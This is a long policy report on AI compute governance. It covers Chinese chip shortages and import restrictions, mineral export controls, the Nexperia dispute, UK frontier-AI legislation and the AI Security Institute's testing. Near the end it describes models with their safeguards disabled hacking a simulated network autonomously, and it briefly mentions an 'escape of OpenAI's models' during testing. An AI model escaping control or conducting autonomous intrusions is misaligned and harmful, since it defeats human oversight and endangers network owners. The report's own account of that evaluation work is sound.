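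The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, that figure would rise to about 11 per cent.

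The same multiplication for 2026 gives a gap of about 200 times, far more than 25. One possible reason for the difference is that Huawei is still building chips with foreign memory it stockpiled before the restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, gives an estimate close to the larger gap. It says even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. Huawei's present share therefore ranges from under half a per cent to about 4 per cent, depending on what the estimate counts.

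Huawei also cannot easily make each chip faster. Its suppliers must use older manufacturing processes because the Dutch government blocks exports of the most advanced lithography machines to China. Huawei plans to stack circuits to fit more transistors into the same area, but Epoch AI does not expect the first AI chip with this design until 2030.

The shortage has raised prices in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026).

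### Why are the best Chinese models only months behind?

China has little hardware, but Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that its Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by six to seven months.

One reason is that a laboratory needs a large cluster to train a competitive model, but not the world's largest. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible, alongside leaked remarks by the founder of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The arithmetic does not rule it out. If each accelerator were only as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ran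 at 40 per cent of its peak, the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks. This calculation does not show whether Meituan could keep 50,000 chips working together for that long, which is a harder problem.

Chinese companies also rent chips they cannot import. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign clouds amounts to about 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the 2026 figure is more than 1,300 times the licensing threshold for a single data centre under the American rule of 19 November. The forecast predates that rule and could prove far too high if licensing is strict.

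Scarcity has also pushed developers to use their chips more efficiently. The research firm SemiAnalysis cites as examples processing many users' requests together and splitting the stages of answering a request between machines. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still ran most of its output on Western hardware and that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek was saying that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode.

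A new chip is easier to use for running a finished model than for training one. If one machine fails, others can take over its requests, whereas a training run needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that China's domestic chips already run popular models and are starting to be used in training.

Supporters of the American controls can answer that a short lag today does not show that the controls have failed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that a leading model could need millions by 2030. China can assemble 25,000 chips far more easily than millions. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run, which a chip shortage would limit first. But four years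 after the controls began in 2022, Chinese laboratories are still close behind. So far the controls have clearly made computing scarce and expensive in China, but there is much less evidence that they have held back its best models.

### The chips that Beijing keeps out

Part of the shortage now results from China's own restrictions on foreign chips. In April 2025 the American government stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, such as hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such features. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia product made for the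 Chinese market. In November 2025, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that those in an early stage of construction had to remove any foreign ones.

The more powerful H200 is a clearer test because Washington approved large sales of it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export licensing, told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

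By then Beijing was preparing to let in some foreign chips. Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, but should favour Chinese processors for running models. AsiaOne, citing The Information, reports that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

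The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was understood to allow it up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. The companies could therefore use American chips in data centres abroad, while those at home remained a market for domestic suppliers.

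In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet approved to enter the mainland. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If all the chips in Hong Kong could work together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five days.

That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Hong Kong may hold many chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or Reuters' two sources may have overstated the number. The evidence that Beijing was withholding approval for large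 imports does not depend on the exact figure.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent. In early December 2026, an H200 needed both an American export licence and Chinese permission to enter mainland China, and Beijing was granting few of these permissions. China has not published a general rule that buyers could consult.

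Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters. The Chinese government is therefore holding back demand that would otherwise go to an American supplier.

Keeping the H200 out leaves China with less computing power in 2026 than it could have had. The policy cannot be meant only to protect Huawei's current sales, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. It makes more sense over a longer period, because developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch later, and a guaranteed home market gives Chinese firms a reason to build new factories. Chinese buyers had also seen from Washington's reversals over the H20 how quickly an American supply could stop.

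Officials also favor Chinese suppliers for the machines that make chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that companies seeking approval for new chip factories had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. The authorities had not published this requirement, and they relaxed it for advanced production lines where no adequate Chinese machine existed.

These import restrictions make it harder to estimate the effect of US export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The reported stockpile in Hong Kong is a fifth of that number. Since Washington eased its H200 policy in January, Chinese policy has accounted for a growing part of the shortfall.

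### Minerals that other countries need

China has far more influence over the supply of certain metals than over that of leading AI chips, which it cannot withhold from the United States because the United States designs better ones. Gallium is used in power electronics, radar and some specialised chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Rare earths are a group of 17 metallic elements, several of which are essential for strong magnets. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

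In July 2023, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August, whatever the destination. The United States was already restricting AI chips, and the Netherlands was about to restrict more lithography machines. In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and other chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

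The Chinese government suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026, but the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). American buyers still need a Chinese exporter with a licence, and a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force.

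China added rare earths to its export controls in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Since then exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these elements, including dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers add these two to the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Global Rift notes that the licence requirement has stayed in force throughout the truce.

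| Chinese outward measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, all destinations | April 2025 | In force |
| Six notices on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
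| Licences for exporting listed AI technologies | August 2020 | In force |

These measures limit computing power less directly than a chip control does. An AI processor is mostly silicon, and a data centre that already has its chips can keep running without new gallium. The effect is further up the supply chain, where chipmaking machines depend on magnets, lasers and optical parts. A prolonged shortage could slow production of those machines, but manufacturers would have some time to draw on stocks or find another supplier.

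### The October 2025 package

China issued its broadest controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to firms at least half-owned by companies on its blacklist. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices (55 to 58, 61 and 62). They covered industrial diamonds and other very hard materials, five more rare earths, equipment for processing rare earths, battery and graphite products, and related technical assistance.

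Notice 61 applied Chinese law to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a licence from Beijing to export a listed item, such as a magnet, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value. The notice also covered items that foreign factories made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the rare earths came from elsewhere. A Japanese manufacturer could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell magnets to a customer in South Korea. American chip controls apply to foreign factories in the same way.

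The notice singled out advanced chips. Chinese officials would decide case by case on applications for items to be used in:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes all leading AI processors
- developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment or materials for producing and testing such chips
- developing AI with potential military uses.

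Even if Beijing had approved every application, the requirement would have shown Chinese officials the supply chains of TSMC, Samsung and ASML and let them delay supplies. Enforcing it would have been difficult because Chinese officials cannot inspect a magnet factory in Japan. They would have relied on suppliers' declarations and on the threat to stop selling metal to a company that broke the rules.

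Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026. The foreign-content rule was due to begin on 1 December 2025, so it has never applied. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a lasting trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported that Washington also formalised its side of the extension. The notices take effect in January unless they are suspended again or repealed.

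### AI technology that cannot leave without permission

China also controls some AI software and know-how through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and recommendation systems that use personal data. If a technology requires a licence, a company needs official consent before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, and the licence itself before it exports the technology.

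The timing connected the change to TikTok, because President Trump had ordered the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business that same month. ByteDance now needed Beijing's approval to include the recommendation algorithm, the most valuable part of the deal, in a sale.

Beijing has restricted large language models much less, and lets Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest ones. Because anyone can download these weights, Beijing can't use them in a negotiation as it can a recommendation algorithm that only ByteDance holds. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies that cannot yet sell them many chips. The government could later use the catalogue to limit language models more strictly if it came to see them as an asset to withhold.

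### How a Dutch intervention stopped car plants in Canada

The clearest example of China withholding chips involves very simple ones made by Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands that grew out of Philips. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion components a year, which do jobs such as switching headlights and helping to control airbags and brakes. It makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe, sends them to China for cutting, packaging and testing, and ships the finished parts to customers worldwide. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020.

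From 2023 Nexperia and the Dutch economics ministry discussed how to protect the company's technology and make its management more independent of Wingtech, its sole owner. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), by the law firm CMS, says they reached agreements that, in the ministry's view, the company did not keep. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American technology. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half-owned by companies on the list. The rule would apply to Nexperia after 60 days.

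The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened the next day under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) says that for a year the company could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without permission. The government said it acted because the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

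In a separate case, Nexperia's other directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam on 1 October. The court, which handles disputes over company management, suspended Zhang and, after a hearing, put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese business and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. The ban covered one company, but carmakers had designed its parts into their vehicles and could not quickly approve replacements. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its Dongguan plant on 26 October, which deepened the split between the Dutch and Chinese parts of the company.

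Honda halved production at its plant in Alliston, Ontario, on 27 October and planned to shut it three days later, Caixin Global reported. Its plant in Celaya, Mexico, stopped on 28 October. The trade publication CDG News (2025) obtained a dealer memo that put the number of affected Honda and Acura vehicles at about 110,000. Honda expected the shortage to cost it 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), according to Reuters' *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. Reuters' *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers* (2025) named Mercedes-Benz and Nissan among the other manufacturers looking for supplies or feeling the effects.

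The ban ended through talks between Trump and Xi, after which the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China agreed to let Nexperia's exports resume. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry dates the ban's revocation to 31 October. In practice, the ministry reopened trade by granting exemptions. DW reported that these first went to exporters that met the ministry's criteria, and TechInformed reported that chips with civilian uses were exempted about a week later. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order, and the Dutch government (2025) called China's measures a show of goodwill.

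Dutch and Chinese officials disagree about who started the dispute. The Dutch government says it issued its order because of bad management at one company and was not targeting any country. The long discussions before 2025 and the directors' petition support that account. However, American officials had told the Dutch that Zhang would have to go if Nexperia was to avoid trade restrictions, according to a court filing described in *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (Corder and Chan, 2026). The order also came one day after the American rule. That rule probably explains the timing, though concern about Zhang's conduct can explain why the Dutch intervened.

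China's pressure only partly worked. The Dutch government gave up its emergency powers after seven weeks, but the independent court left Wingtech without control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Nexperia says its Chinese managers have refused wafers on normal commercial terms, opened unauthorised bank accounts and taken company seals, which Chinese firms use to sign contracts. Wingtech says the Dutch side has treated it unfairly because it is Chinese.

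The two sides then went to court in both countries. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and in August the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

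On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China. The administrators are now looking for investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the administrators say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated from the rest of the group.

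Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, which would reduce the harm to its customers from another Chinese export ban. American chip controls have similarly pushed China to develop its own processors.

### Retaliation, bargaining or lasting policy?

China clearly withholds goods from other countries, as well as being denied them. The Nexperia ban stopped shipments outright, and the ban on sending gallium to the United States lasted almost a year. Its licensing rules are harder to judge because the commerce ministry does not publish enough detail about its decisions to show how often it refuses licences. Huawei's chips are absent from foreign markets because the company kept them for customers at home, so this is not an example of China denying chips to other countries.

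The timing of several measures suggests retaliation. Beijing acted against Nexperia four days after the Dutch order, and against American buyers of gallium one day after new American controls. It then used these measures in negotiations, suspending or lifting them when it got something in return. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in 2025 that the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart shipments of key materials.

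Other controls have outlasted the events that prompted them. Exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium since 2023 and for seven rare earths since April 2025, and these requirements stayed in place through two rounds of tariff cuts and a truce. They apply to exports to all countries, including those that have never restricted chip sales. Even if the controls began as retaliation, China now keeps them permanently so that it can see who buys its materials and block sales when it chooses.

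Of China's measures, the restrictions on Nvidia's chips are the hardest to explain as retaliation. Beijing kept most H200s out after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, whereas a government that objected only to American denial would have let them in. It has eased the restrictions only slightly, when its laboratories needed more training capacity. Repealing every American chip control might therefore not restore Nvidia's former position in China.

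The October 2025 notices could still be repealed or take effect. China has used them in bargaining for more than a year, but it also wrote a detailed system for controlling foreign-made goods, which it didn't need if it wanted only a threat to trade away. Repeal under a permanent deal would suggest that the notices were mainly for bargaining. If they take effect on 10 January, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could need licences from both Washington and Beijing for parts of the same supply chain.

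## What can the UK government learn about or stop in AI training?

No UK law in force in early December 2026 requires a developer to report, test or pause a training run because of its size, and none contains a training-compute threshold. A company could train a model in Britain with 10^26 FLOP without telling the government. Most of what British officials know about frontier models comes from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them with the developers' permission.

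UK regulators apply existing laws to AI. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists laws on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. Data protection law has come closest to stopping a training run. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, asked it to. LinkedIn suspended similar training that September.

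The regulator can demand information, audit a company and order it to stop using personal data, which almost any large collection of text from the web contains. But it can act only to protect privacy, so it would have no grounds to object to a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks if the developer had obtained all its data lawfully. Meta went ahead with training within months, after making it easier for users to opt out.

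Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations to deal with an emergency. No government used that power in the Act's first 20 years, and a training run that had not yet harmed anyone might not count as an emergency. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that members of the House of Lords wanted new emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

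### What happened to the frontier AI bill?

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but did not include an AI bill. That autumn, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described a short bill that would have made the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and given the AI Security Institute more independence from ministers.

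The bill was delayed into 2025. By that summer ministers were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which they did not expect to introduce before the next parliamentary session. They were in a dispute with musicians, writers and publishers over training data, and press reports said they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration.

The government of Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by September 2026, has sent mixed signals. In September, a spokesperson said existing law might not always be sufficient. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government divided over how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

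By December ministers had delayed the bill. They want countries to agree common safeguards during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and would introduce a dedicated law only afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December.

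Reynolds argued that because the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, a British law could not control their development and might lead companies to keep them out of Britain. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds told the BBC this would be "counterproductive".

The government now relies on these models for its own security. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments. That work would be harder to continue if American companies stopped supplying their best models.

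Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites these figures as a warning against new British powers. However, the UK had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its delays. If EU regulation accounts for the whole difference between the EU and the UK, it affected about four in every hundred releases. This matters, especially if one of the four is a model that defenders urgently need, but it is far from a general loss of access.

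The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, on which Labour MPs hold seven of the 11 seats, wants the government to act sooner. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework. These include the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, require incident reports or halt a release, and insufficient controls on training and on models used only within a company. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

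The committee agrees with Reynolds that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the strongest models, and it also wants an international convention. It disagrees with the government mainly about the order. The committee wants domestic measures in the short and medium term, while ministers want to try for an international agreement first. If the G20 talks produce nothing in 2027, the government will have gone three years without a bill to fulfil its manifesto promise.

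### Has anyone proposed a British compute threshold?

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the previous Conservative government suggested identifying the most capable general-purpose models by a combination of training compute and benchmark scores, but set no figure. Labour's manifesto described its targets for regulation as the developers of the most powerful models, and also didn't define which models those were.

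Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill that would create an AI authority and require companies that use AI to appoint a responsible officer. The bill contains no compute threshold. The Commons committee called for "risk thresholds", but these are limits on how much danger society should accept, which a regulator could not determine from a FLOP total.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using training compute as a first filter in a 2024 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but they did not recommend a threshold for the UK. If the UK adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, companies that already notify the EU would have little extra work, and British officials would hear about the same models while they were still in training.

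### Rules for the buildings

In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, as energy and water systems already were. Operators can expect priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, during an attack or a serious outage. The designation does not require operators to report what their customers are computing.

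The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, goes further. By October 2026 it had reached a late stage in the House of Lords. *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, lists data centres among the businesses the bill would newly regulate, along with companies that manage other firms' computer systems and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, explains that operators would have to manage security risks and report significant incidents in two stages, within 24 and 72 hours.

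The bill covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. One megawatt can power about 800 of the 16,000-TPP chips from the earlier examples. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. But a developer with its own site just under 10 megawatts could finish the same run in about five weeks and stay outside the rules.

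Officials would learn little more about training from larger sites. Operators would report only attacks and failures, so officials would not hear about a training run that goes smoothly. In many data centres the operator supplies only space, power and cooling, and cannot see what runs on a tenant's servers. If hackers broke in to steal a valuable unreleased model, the operator could have to report the break-in, and officials might then learn of the model.

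On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith describes much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

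The two descriptions are compatible, because the amendment leaves much of the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act. Ministers still have to consult industry on that detail, so the amendment does not yet require any developer to test its models. If ministers used the powers as fully as Smith fears, Britain would have a form of frontier AI regulation without passing a frontier AI bill. But the powers would be triggered by a model's use in an essential service, so they would not cover a model still in training.

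Another set of amendments, from August, would give ministers a more direct way to halt training. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that ministers could order companies in critical sectors, including data centres, to stop using a supplier's products or to disable equipment already installed. They would have to act on national security grounds but could keep the supplier's name secret. An order to switch off a particular make of server would interrupt any training run on it. However, the power is meant for untrustworthy suppliers, and ministers might struggle to justify using it against a developer just for training a dangerous model on ordinary chips.

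Planning authorities learn about a data centre before construction, through an application that shows the size of the buildings, the expected demand for power and water, and the backup generators. The council can set conditions on noise or traffic, and developers of the largest projects can ask for a minister to decide nationally instead. Planners do not learn from this process who will rent the servers or what model those customers will train.

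The government has also created AI Growth Zones, where it offers data-centre developers quicker planning, help with grid connections and, in some places, cheaper electricity. In 2025 it invited bids for sites that could obtain at least 500 megawatts by 2030. That could power roughly 350,000 advanced chips and their cooling, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in eight or nine days. Officials will therefore know where in Britain such a run is physically possible. The grid operator will also see when a site is using a lot of power, but it cannot tell from a meter reading whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

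A simple way for ministers to learn more would be to make cheap power in the zones conditional on reporting any very large training run. The conditions so far concern land, electricity and benefits to the local area. Similarly, China's planners know the sites in detail, but no rule connects that knowledge to the models.

### What the AI Security Institute gets from developers

The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Narayan says it has more than 100 technical specialists. Developers let them use a new model before its release, usually through an online connection that leaves the weights on the company's computers. Testers try to make the model help with hacking or biological weapons, and look for ways around its safeguards. Some companies also provide a version with those safeguards switched off, so testers can see what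 the model could do if a criminal removed them.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. It therefore cannot demand a training-compute figure or a list of models in development. A company decides which version to submit and how long the testers have. If the testers find something alarming, they can warn the company and ministers, but they cannot delay the release.

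Cavanaugh and Camilleri still judge the institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. It has also recruited strong technical staff on government salaries, which many regulators fail to do.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, shows how much voluntary access can produce. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. In April, a model completed an easier test for the first time by attacking a small, weakly defended network, and the institute then worked with the NCSC on harder tests. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

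The two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The NCSC responded that organisations needed to reassess their resilience, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

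Real attacks would be harder, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with the version on sale. But disabling the safeguards also made the test valuable, because outsiders with ordinary accounts could not have run it. An official who knew only the models' training compute could not have predicted that one model would fail every time and its successors would always succeed.

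The findings gave the government no control over the models, both of which OpenAI had already released when the report came out. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's own rating of the models' cyber capabilities as "Critical", so the case is no guide to what would happen if the institute and OpenAI disagreed. The Commons committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in the event of a disagreement.

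### Access that another government can interrupt

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some of the models it most wanted to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Anthropic had made the model, Mythos 5.1, available only to a group of American organisations.

The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico that the reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first and the companies were American, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

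British ministers negotiated with the companies and the US government over the following weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The minister named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The December report on OpenAI's models is better evidence that access had recovered.

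The interruption was short, but it came from the US government, over which British ministers have little influence. The institute could lose access again, even while on good terms with the companies, whenever Washington considers a model especially sensitive. Those are also the models British officials would most want to examine.

A British law might not have prevented this. A UK law like the EU's would have given the institute no right to Mythos 5.1, because the EU's duties apply to models that companies offer in its market, and Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale in Britain. A wider law could have required Anthropic to provide the model, but the company would then have had to choose between a British order and a request from the White House, which had shown in June that it could force Anthropic's products off the market.

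The EU's experience also suggests that legal powers do not quickly produce knowledge. The AI Office can demand access to a model, but by late autumn it had publicly used only written questions in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. British testers, who have no such power, were meanwhile using OpenAI's newest model, with its safeguards off, to attack a simulated network. The EU unit's small staff helps explain the difference. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them.

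The institute's advantage over the European Commission is in the depth of what it learns. The Commission can learn of a large model while it is still in training, whereas the institute usually sees one near the end of its development. The institute also has no right to be told about a model that a company keeps for internal use, or about a failure during testing such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July.

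The case for legislation is strongest for incident reporting. A company with something embarrassing to disclose has the least reason to volunteer it, and a duty to report would not require it to hand over a sensitive model. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how companies could report near misses and would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how AI systems are developed. Even the United States may have moved ahead on incident reporting. The Straits Times reported that President Trump's AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, though it did not specify a legal basis.

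Britain would also have more leverage over some developers than Reynolds's argument implies. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is headquartered in London. Even if Google trained a model in a data centre abroad, a British reporting duty could still apply to the managers and researchers in London who know the size of the training run and what went wrong in testing.

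## Which chip exports does the UK control?

The UK has no compute threshold for training runs, but since April 2024 it has required a licence to export the fastest chips, those above a set compute threshold, to any country. The EU followed about 19 months later, and the two thresholds are now the same. British companies design processors, but no British factory makes leading AI chips, so most of the chips the rule covers are American products being exported from Britain.

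### From PL9013 to the 500 series

The original entry, PL9013.a.4, covered chips that had a TPP of 6,000 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. That rate counted traffic in both directions but excluded traffic to the chip's own working memory. Fast links matter because the chips in a training cluster constantly share results. *NTE 2025/06* (2025), from the Export Control Joint Unit, which runs British export licensing, described the target as the chips most suitable for AI training. Related entries covered computers containing these chips and the technology to develop or produce them.

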